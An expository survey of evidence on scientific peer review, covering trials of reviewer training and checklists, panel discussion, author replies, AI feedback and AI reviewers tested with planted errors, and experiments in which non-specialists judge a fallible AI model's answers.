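Training may need to last longer than a short course to work. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, tried a longer programme at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Over four years, they randomly assigned some of the journal's new reviewers a mentor from the top 5% of its reviewers. For each of the new reviewer's first three reviews, the pair read the same manuscript and were supposed to discuss it by phone or email. Across 490 reviews, editors gave the 24 mentored reviewers an average of 3.5 out of 5 and the 22 others 3.4.

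The trial is a weak test of mentoring because the new reviewers received little of it. They contacted their mentors an average of 2.6 times over three reviews, and nobody had trained the mentors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in ratings runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so a useful gain remains possible. Houry and colleagues also used editors' ratings instead of counting errors, and an editor who hasn't checked the paper can't tell what a review missed.

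*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of randomised trials at biomedical journals up to June 2015. Five comparisons of training, mentoring or feedback, with 616 reviewers, showed no overall effect on review quality. But the results varied widely, and four of the five comparisons came from *Annals of Emergency Medicine*.

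When journals told reviewers that authors or other reviewers would see their names, the quality of their reviews rose slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their odds of recommending rejection fell by 44%. Reviewers who sign may write more carefully, or they may just be more polite. Signing did not help the BMJ's reviewers find more planted errors.

### Extra reviewers and checklists

Adding a reviewer with a specific skill has worked better than training existing reviewers. Cobo and colleagues' trial of added statistical reviewers at *Medicina Clínica* also tested a checklist based on reporting guidelines, which list the details a paper should include. The best-known guidelines for randomised trials are CONSORT.

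Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with others from the same journal. Adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.98. This estimate comes from only 105 manuscripts, because the researchers left out those that had both a statistical reviewer and a checklist. The checklist's estimated effect was 0.19, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.61, so it may have had no effect.

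The scale behind these figures measures how clearly and fully a paper describes the research, not the quality of the research. A poor analysis therefore scores higher if a statistician persuades the authors to describe it more clearly.

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested more specific help on 24 reports of randomised trials submitted to BMJ Open. For half of them, a researcher who knew the CONSORT guidelines well checked eight essential items, such as how the trial had allocated patients to treatments and who knew the allocation. The researcher listed what was missing, with examples of good wording, and the editor sent the list to the authors along with the ordinary reviews. The papers in this group adequately reported an average of 7.01 items, compared with 5.68 in the other group.

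Authors evidently add missing details when told precisely what to add. Producing the list took an average of 87 minutes per paper, which is a lot for eight items when a whole review takes a few hours. The estimated effect is also uncertain, because the journal rejected six of the manuscripts before revision and Blanco and colleagues had to assign them final scores by formula.

Complete reporting makes errors easier to find but does not remove them. The paper on the invented migraine trial described the midnight coin toss, so a reviewer with a checklist could mark the method of allocation as reported but would still have to work out why the method was bad.

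### Novices with a checklist tool

Checking a manuscript for missing details is simple enough for beginners. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019), 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial each assessed one manuscript with an online tool. The tool broke eight CONSORT topics into yes-or-no questions. Another question was whether the authors had switched the trial's primary outcome, the main result they had registered in advance. The researchers completed a training module and were asked to spend no more than 30 minutes on the manuscript.

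The researchers compared the novices' answers with reports from the journals' own reviewers on the same manuscripts, which had an average of 2.5 reviewers each. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials, provided the answers treated as correct.

| | Inadequate items flagged: novices | Inadequate items flagged: usual reviewers | Adequate items flagged: novices | Adequate items flagged: usual reviewers |
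|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight reporting topics | 86% | 20% | 39% | 23% |
| Trial registration | 89% | 11% | 5% | 12% |
| Method of randomisation | 76% | 34% | 15% | 24% |
| Harms to patients | 97% | 10% | 92% | 25% |
| Switched primary outcome | 61% | 11% | 23% | 2% |

The usual reviewers were slightly more likely to question the completeness of an adequate item than of an inadequate one, so their comments did not help an editor identify which details were missing. The novices did much better overall, but they also flagged many items that the experts considered adequate. When the experts re-examined the false positives without knowing who had flagged them, they changed their minds about only eight of 372.

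The novices' performance depended heavily on the topic. They were excellent at checking whether authors had registered the trial, but they flagged the reporting of harms in nearly every paper, whether or not anything was missing. During training, they had answered every registration exercise correctly but only 41% of those on harms. A checklist seems to help most when its questions have obvious answers.

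Chauvin and colleagues did not randomly assign manuscripts to the two methods, but both groups assessed the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain the gap. A bigger problem is that the novices had only one job while the usual reviewers had many, so the study can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of having nothing else to do. Either way, a journal could give this job to a junior reviewer and leave someone more experienced to judge the validity of the research.

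### Discussion among reviewers

Reviewers who discuss a paper usually agree more afterward. If discussion also moves them closer to the truth, separate groups that discuss the same paper should end up agreeing more with one another.

The available evidence suggests that discussion doesn't make reviewers' assessments more reliable. In an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000), described in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion raised agreement within each pair but not between pairs. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studies of grant panels similarly found that discussion reduced disagreement among members without making the final score more reliable.

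Discussion can bring the members of each panel into agreement without bringing the panels closer together. Suppose one panel gives a proposal scores of 3, 5 and 7, and another gives it 6, 7 and 8. If discussion moves everyone to their panel's average, everyone on the first panel now gives a 5 and everyone on the second gives a 7. The panels' averages are still two points apart, as they were before the discussion.

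Scores at ICML 2020 followed this pattern. During the discussion of 1,544 papers, the spread of each paper's scores shrank by about a fifth, while the average score rose by only 0.01 on a six-point scale. An organiser who saw only the final scores would overestimate how much the reviewers had agreed.

Discussion changes some decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Bringing in different people may matter more. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funder that added patients and other stakeholders to its panels in a second phase of review. Of the 25 top-scoring proposals after that phase, 12 had not been in the top 25 before. There was no comparison group, so ordinary variation between reviews could explain some of the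 change.

Scientists and non-scientists on those panels agreed closely after discussion, but some participants said they perceived a hierarchy among reviewers. The agreement may therefore partly reflect deference.

### The first speaker

If people defer to whoever speaks first, the outcome of a discussion could depend on who starts it. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this on the same 1,544 ICML papers, chosen because the reviewers disagreed and the decision looked close. For a random half of the papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order.

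Reviewers did not always comply, but the intervention strongly affected who spoke first. When a reviewer opened the discussion, that person's initial score averaged 4.03 in the positive-first group and 2.76 in the negative-first group. ICML accepted 21% of the papers in the positive-first group and 25% of those in the negative-first group. Deference to the first speaker would have produced the opposite pattern, and chance could explain the difference. The confidence interval for the positive-first group's acceptance rate runs from 8 percentage points below the other group's to 1 point above it, which makes a large first-speaker effect unlikely.

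Earlier studies found that the first proposal in a group discussion often predicted the group's decision. In some of those studies, people chose whether to speak first, and those who did may also have been more assertive. The ICML experiment separates the effect of speaking first from the speaker's personality. It does not show that a forceful reviewer has no influence, or that the reviewers reached the right decisions.

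### Author replies

Authors' answers to their reviews rarely change much. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, collected figures from several conferences:

| Conference | Change after author replies |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 9.8% of reviews changed score |
| ACL 2018 | 13% of scores changed, probably affecting the acceptance of 6.6% of papers |
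| CHI 2020 | The average score moved by at least half a point for 8% of papers with replies, and by a full point for 0.3% |

Authors want the opportunity anyway. In a survey at a programming-languages conference in 2015, 96% agreed that they should be able to reply.

One possible reason for the small changes is anchoring, in which people start from an initial estimate and adjust it too little when they learn more. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking 108 researchers to review an invented paper whose main result appeared in an animated figure. Half of the reviewers saw only a frozen frame, in which the method barely improved on the baseline. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the working animation, in which the improvement was much larger, and let them revise their scores.

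Participants who saw the frozen frame first gave the evidence an average of 1.91 out of 4, then raised this to 2.39 after seeing the animation. Participants who saw the animation from the start gave it 2.35. The first group's average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, compared with 6.04 in the second group. Neither remaining difference between the groups was statistically significant, but scores varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate amount of anchoring.

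The correction in this experiment was also unusually clear, because nobody could dispute that the figure had been frozen, and the authors were not to blame. A real author typically argues that a reviewer has misunderstood something or promises to fix a problem, and the reviewer may have good reason to doubt them. The conference figures can't show whether reviewers change their scores too rarely, because nobody knows how many of the replies were right.

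### The difference between author replies and debate

Author replies are a little like debate between AI systems, since in both cases a better-informed party tries to persuade a less informed one. But author replies lack the informed opponent found in a debate, who has a reason to expose anything false or misleading in the other side's argument.

Reviewers can object to an author's reply, but they usually know less about the work than the author does and gain little by winning the argument. Many don't respond, and at NeurIPS in 2016 reviewers joined the discussion after the replies for only about a third of reviews. An author who makes a plausible but false claim about the data may therefore face no challenge from anyone who knows it is false.

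The modest effect of author replies is therefore poor evidence against debate, though a larger effect would not have supported it either. A proper test would require a conference to ask another specialist, with access to the same data and code, to argue against the author's reply, which none of these trials did. A later section covers experiments on debate itself.

### AI feedback on reviews

The largest trial of AI help took place at ICLR in 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system that read each paper and its review and suggested how the reviewer could fix vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. Two language models drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or trivial ones and a fifth formatted the result. The system ran automatic tests on the feedback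 before sending it. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for feedback and sent it on 18,946 of them. The rest received none, mostly because the system judged that they didn't need it. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 14 words more than those in the control group, and authors' replies were 6% longer.

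The feedback had little visible effect on judgments. Average score changes did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did acceptance rates (32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none).

Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues drew these cases only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so they do not represent everyone who received feedback. The revised reviews were also longer on average, which may have made them look better, as padding did in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment.

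The trial did not measure whether reviewers found more real errors or withdrew mistaken criticisms, so it does not show whether the reviews became more correct. The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because the researchers had instructed it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. Most of its suggestions were for reviewers to be more specific, which can make a mistaken criticism more convincing even though it makes a sound one more useful.

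Some published examples show how a review can improve in form without further checking. One reviewer had complained that a paper applied its method to too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions to ask the authors, and the reviewer copied them word for word. Another had asked how the method performed on the language model Llama. When the system pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

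### AI reports that check a paper's claims

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that examines the paper itself. It extracts the paper's claims and checks them against earlier research, the paper's derivations and its code, which it runs where possible. It then gives the reviewer a report that labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified and links the claim to the evidence.

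Running a paper's code can expose problems that the text doesn't show. One paper presented a method for generating 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview ran the code with "university campus" and then with "industrial district", and the image generator received the same description both times. But of the 28 papers with code in the main evaluation, only eight produced a result that FactReview could use to assess a claim.

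To test whether the reports help people, the researchers recruited ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience. The students reviewed 36 papers under three conditions, with a different student for each condition on any given paper:

| Help | Known issues found per paper | Time per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 minutes |
| Codex, a general-purpose AI agent | 7.1 | 33.7 minutes |
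| FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 minutes |

Students with FactReview found 68% more issues in 74.1% less time. Unlike the ICLR trial, this study partly measured correctness, because assessors compared each student's findings with a list of known issues without knowing what help the student had received.

The list may favour FactReview because part of that system proposed the original claims. Human annotators removed invalid claims and added others, but they may still have missed the same kinds of problems as the system. If so, a student who repeated the system's findings would score better than one who found something new.

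The study also doesn't report how many mistaken criticisms the students made in each condition. But in a separate test, participants inspected findings from FactReview that were missing from the human reviews and accepted 84.6% of its judgments, compared with 72.9% for Codex. A reviewer who copied everything from a FactReview report would therefore probably include some bad criticisms.

Students with FactReview still missed many of the known issues. The researchers drew the 36 papers from a set of 60, and their totals imply that those 60 had an average of at least 22 known issues each. If the 36 were typical, unaided students found at most about a quarter of the issues, close to the detection rates in the medical experiments, and students with FactReview found at most about 40%. The system alone had flagged 77% of the issues in the 60 papers. The students may have left out correct warnings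 because they considered them unimportant or did not take the time to check them.

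## Planted errors and expert ratings as tests of AI reviewers

AI systems can also review a paper without a person choosing which of their comments to pass on. Researchers test them mainly by planting errors in papers, as Schroter and colleagues did to test the BMJ's reviewers. In 2026 the best systems found 70 to 80% of the planted errors. Scientists who rated both AI and human criticisms found them about equally useful, but AI reviewers repeated one another far more than human reviewers did. AI systems did much worse at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer.

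### Three benchmarks

Litvak started from a list of 62 kinds of error in psychology papers, from faulty statistics to conclusions that generalize beyond the people studied. The AI systems easily found the first batch of planted errors, so Litvak made subtler ones, partly by deleting text. For example, Litvak removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis needed and a sentence in another paper explaining how its authors had calculated their main measure.

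In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subjects, including econometrics and genomics. The errors were changed formulas, false claims, faulty reasoning and flaws in experimental design or analysis. The review system OpenAIReview, using the model GPT-5.5, did best. It found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 reading the whole paper in one pass. OpenAIReview, which the team also runs as a public website, reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, so it can notice when a passage contradicts something several sections earlier.

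*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on astrophysics and machine-learning papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the originals. An AI agent planted errors in citations, numbers and mathematics, along with general faults such as a contradiction between two sections. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value, and a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion. The team spread the errors over three copies of each paper and left a fourth copy clean.

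| | Litvak | Nguyen and colleagues | Zubeldia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 in psychology | Eight subjects | 15 in astrophysics, 15 in machine learning |
| Planted errors | 100 | Four kinds | 357, of four types |
| Best system found | 71% | 71.6% | 70.6% (astrophysics), 81.1% (machine learning) |
| Worst system found | 30% | 12.3% | 1.1% (astrophysics), 1.7% (machine learning) |
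| Evidence on false positives | None | Users' complaints | Flags raised on clean copies |

The wide range between best and worst comes partly from the choice of model. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

Instructions mattered about as much. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence request and 61.0% with detailed instructions. It only read the paper before replying to the short request, but with the detailed instructions it wrote 21 scripts to check the papers' figures.

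Two small models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3% of the errors in both fields, even though their training data included machine-learning papers or reviews. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes a newer model of this kind that keeps a log of the evidence for and against each of a paper's claims. The model found 27% of the logical errors in a different benchmark, compared with 21% for its strongest competitor.

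### Errors that the systems missed

The seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about whether the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. A careful reviewer would ask about these, because without them a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. Omissions are hard to notice because the remaining text is still consistent.

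Citation errors were also hard, because the evidence is in another paper. Zubeldia and colleagues built their own system, Skepthical, which has to download the cited papers and check the author's claims against them. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. Most of the errors Skepthical missed were in claims it had not selected for checking.

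In machine learning, looking up the references gave no advantage. Skepthical, which looked them up, found 53.3% of the citation errors, while Claude Code found 60.0% without opening the cited papers. The models seem to know that literature better. The machine-learning errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, were also easier to recognise from general knowledge. Like human specialists, the models could sometimes use their knowledge of the field when the text alone was not enough.

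### False positives

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on the clean copies and had other AI models and automatic checks judge the problems each one reported. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reported problems were clearly false. But across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical problems reported in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of the general issues reported.

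Telling a model what to look for increased both its detections and its false alarms. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 show this most clearly:

| Length of instructions | Errors found, astrophysics | Flags judged false, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Flags judged false, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 words | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| 471 words | 52.5% | 19.3% | 65.9% | 10.9% |
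| 5,946 words | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |

In astrophysics, the longest instructions kept the gain in detection and removed most of the extra false alarms. A benchmark that counted only detections would have scored the two longer versions equally.

The false positive rates are less certain than the detection rates. One of the researchers checked the AI judges' detection verdicts for a single paper and agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five, the judges had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. Nobody checked the false positive verdicts this way. Skepthical's own mathematics module also judged the mathematical flags. This may have favoured Skepthical, which had already used that module to check its claims.

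A human editor using the best system in Litvak's test might have to sort through about 51 comments per paper, or 512 across the ten papers. The system found about seven planted errors in each paper, and nobody knows how many of its other comments were right. Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, though GPT-5.5 with less reasoning made 704 comments and caught only 66 errors.

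Users of OpenAIReview's website gave its comments 1.44 positive votes for every negative one. Nguyen and colleagues report that most complaints were about false positives and trivial points. Authors may dislike a correct criticism, so their votes are a rough guide to accuracy.

### Comparison with human detection rates

Litvak's benchmark and the BMJ's test differ in too many ways to show that AI, at 71% in the first, is more than twice as good as the BMJ's reviewers, who found 29% in the second.

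The BMJ experiment and the AI benchmarks differ most in their planted errors. The BMJ experiment used faults in the design, analysis and interpretation of clinical trials, while the AI benchmarks also include reversed signs in equations and percentages that add up to more than 100. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 79.5% of the numerical errors in astrophysics but only 18.2% of the citation errors, so its overall score depends heavily on how many of each the experimenters planted. Litvak also made the errors harder after the systems found the first batch too easily, so the score depends on when that process stopped.

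The human and AI reviewers also had different tasks. The BMJ's reviewers had to recommend a decision on the whole paper, and some may have stopped once they had found enough to reject it. Many of the AI systems were told to look for specific kinds of error, and none had other work waiting. People scored the BMJ reviews, whereas AI models did most of the scoring in the newer tests.

A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same altered papers, instructions and scoring. Neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues had people review the altered papers. The FactReview study scored people and AI against the same list of issues, but part of the AI system had helped write the list.

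These rates will also soon be out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these tests. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date.

### Scientists' ratings of human and AI criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviews of the same papers without planting errors. They used 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, which had published the human reviews. Three AI agents reviewed the originally submitted versions. The agents could read the supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publisher's own site. Then 45 scientists in the relevant subfields spent 469 hours rating whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, significant and supported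 by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant.

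The format may have helped the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms each, while human reviews averaged 8.8, and a low limit encourages reviewers to leave out typing errors. Kim and colleagues, however, consider the limit a disadvantage for the AI. In a later automated test, raising the limit to 15 for a newer model did not lower the share of good criticisms, so any benefit from the limit may be small. The AI reviewers also had to attach quotations to every criticism, which probably raised their scores for evidence and made their reviews easy to recognise.

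Experts often disagreed about which criticisms were incorrect. Two scientists rated the same 908 criticisms and agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28 because nearly all ratings were positive. If the two raters were about equally strict, these figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less sensitive to such lopsided ratings, which gives 0.82.

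The scientists' comments help explain the pattern. They most often complained that AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but the rater explained that the CERN laboratory keeps that material internal and does not expect authors to share it. AI reviewers also reported information as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper gave an equation for doing so.

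Scientists praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading the code. One admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes too long. AI reviewers may therefore be most useful for work that human reviewers could do but usually skip.

This study had no complete list of the papers' flaws, so it can't show how many a reviewer missed, however good the reviewer's criticisms were. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study also provides little evidence of how well AI reviewers recognise papers that a journal should reject.

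### Overlap between reviewers

To find out how much reviewers repeat one another, Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. They counted a pair as a match if both criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. An AI model classified the 65,704 pairs, and the researchers corrected the totals for its estimated error rate. About 21.0% of the pairs from two different AI reviewers matched, compared with 3.1% of the pairs from two human reviewers. (The detailed results give 20.9% and 3.4%.)

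These percentages are calculated over all possible pairs of criticisms, one from each reviewer, so two AI reviewers can share far more than a fifth of their criticisms. Suppose two reviewers each make the same four criticisms. Only four of the 16 pairs match, so the overlap is 25% even though the reviews are identical. With nine criticisms each, nine of the 81 pairs match, or 11%.

AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and human reviews 8.8, so the AI figure of 21% is close to its practical maximum, while the human figure is a little over a quarter of its maximum. By this rough calculation, AI reviewers overlap about three times as much as human reviewers, rather than seven. The calculation assumes that all reviews are of average length and that each criticism matches at most one other. Reviewers limited to their most important points may also be more likely to choose the same ones.

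The human figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 7.7%. The researchers tested the AI classifier only on pairs that included an AI criticism, so its error rate on human-only pairs is unknown.

Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel appears to preserve the panel's diversity. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, close to the 26% or so that another human reviewer raised. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

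### Correlated errors in a panel of AI reviewers

AI reviews are cheap (about 30 cents per paper for the best system in Litvak's test), so running several systems and combining their comments is an obvious way to catch errors that one system misses. As with human reviewers, this helps less if the systems miss the same errors.

The last column of this table, calculated from the individual miss rates, shows what the systems would find together if their misses were independent:

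| Study | One system | All systems combined | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, 11 systems | 71% (best) | 93% | More than 99.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, six models running OpenAIReview | 71.6% (best) | 83.3% | 99.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, three AI reviewers (share of human criticisms also raised) | 26.9% (average) | 46.3% | 60.9% |

Combining systems helped in every case, but much less than it would have if their misses had been independent. Together, the three AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study covered as many human criticisms as two independent reviewers would have. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, 16.7% of the errors went undetected by all six models, compared with the less than 1% expected if their misses had been independent.

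Some of this shortfall would occur with any reviewers, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. An editor still needs to know what a panel will miss, whatever the reason. Even a much larger panel of similar systems could have missed Litvak's seven omissions.

Shared mistakes also make false criticisms look more convincing. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20% chance of objecting to a sound method. If their mistakes are independent, at least two will object only about 10% of the time, so a majority vote roughly halves the error rate. If all three have the same mistaken idea of what the field requires, they will object together 20% of the time, and the editor will see unanimous agreement.

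Running the same model again helps little. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors. Using systems that work differently is more promising. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions were among the best systems, and their detections of citation and numerical errors were almost uncorrelated (about 0.04). Skepthical did better on citations because it read the cited papers, and Claude Code did better on numbers because it wrote scripts to check them. The two most similar reviewers in the test had a correlation of 0.54 across all errors.

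### Judging merit

AI reviewers' criticisms partly reflect a paper's overall merit. Nguyen and colleagues paired strong and weak papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, and checked whether the weaker one received more comments. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, counting ties as half. But the researchers had picked papers from opposite extremes, such as the most cited papers and rejected ones that never appeared elsewhere. The models may also have learned in training which papers became famous.

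*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) sets a harder test, in which models must predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. An AI system wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. It treats that researcher's preference as the right answer.

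The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and every other model's score could be explained by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77%. Since guessing gives 50%, kappa is 0.20 for the model and 0.54 for the experts.

No human took the test in the same form as the models. Baig and colleagues estimated the human score by comparing the benchmark's answers with scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. Because there are so few pairs, and many share a proposal, both percentages could easily be off by ten points.

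Even the experts' preferences matched only 53% of the time before discussion, with all levels of confidence included, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgments, and rose further when they required a large gap in scores. These filters leave the cases where experts find the choice easiest.

Some disagreements came from mistakes that a second look could fix. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how the research would turn out, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Unlike in a planted-error test, the model has to predict an opinion, so it could disagree with the researcher and still be right about the research.

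The models also had faults unrelated to taste. Some changed their probability estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. For 18 pairs written in response to the same question, hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points.

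More effort might improve the results. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but most other models did not benefit consistently.

The weakest model scored about 41%. With 92 pairs, that could be bad luck, or the model may tend to rate highly what these researchers rate poorly. Either way, an AI reviewer that is good at finding errors may not be able to tell which research is worth doing.

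## Experiments in which people judge a more capable AI

People who supervise an AI system may know far less about its subject than peer reviewers know about the subject of a paper. Researchers have tested how well people judge an AI system's answers, using questions with known solutions. In several of these experiments, people would have scored higher by accepting every answer than by judging for themselves. This gap closed with some kinds of help but widened with others.

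### Sandwiching

A sandwiching experiment needs a task on which an AI system does better than non-specialists but worse than specialists, so that its ability lies between theirs. It has four steps:

1. Specialists write or verify the correct answers and then stay out of the experiment.
2. Non-specialists answer the questions with help from the AI, which is sometimes wrong.
3. Researchers score these answers against the specialists' and compare the result with what the AI and the non-specialists achieve separately.
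4. If the non-specialists do badly, the researchers change the procedure and try again.

The aim is to find a procedure that would also work on questions no specialist can answer.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first demonstration in 2022. Their participants talked to a language model while answering factual questions from the MMLU test or questions about long stories they did not have time to read. People with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. The model is long obsolete, but the result encouraged the idea that simple conversation might be enough for oversight.

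Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation, that many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. In 399 conversations about MMLU questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

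That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching an error through questioning. If a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions, and the model gets a share *m* right regardless of what the person knows, the two together get

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m* = *m* + *k*(1 − *m*).

With *k* at 20% and *m* at 75%, the pair scores 80%. If the model improves to 99%, the pair scores 99.2%, so the person adds only 0.2 points. The person also never notices the model's errors on questions they couldn't have answered alone, where oversight is most needed.

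The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy, because hard questions may produce both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The strategy also can't explain the gains on the story questions, since nobody knew those answers in advance. On those questions, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy.

### Two experiments on non-specialists with a fallible model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer alone. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe both experiments in detail in a longer version of the paper.

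| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 people from an online research panel | 106 freelancers in the UK |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Way of checking | Conversation with the model, about 7 minutes per question | Online research without AI, about 20 minutes per question |
| Help tested | AI-written arguments for both answers | AI-written suggestions of what to research |
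| Accuracy of the model alone | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of people without the help | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy of people with the help | 73% | 73% |

In the first experiment, participants answered 55% of questions correctly before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Seeing arguments for both answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it made people less inclined to follow the model, and they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. That last result comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating.

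Each participant received exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when asked directly. Participants got 72 of these 192 questions right, or 38%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from information it gave them, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a more capable model that stayed consistent.

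The second experiment gave people more time, better pay and access to outside sources. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and did their research. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answer.

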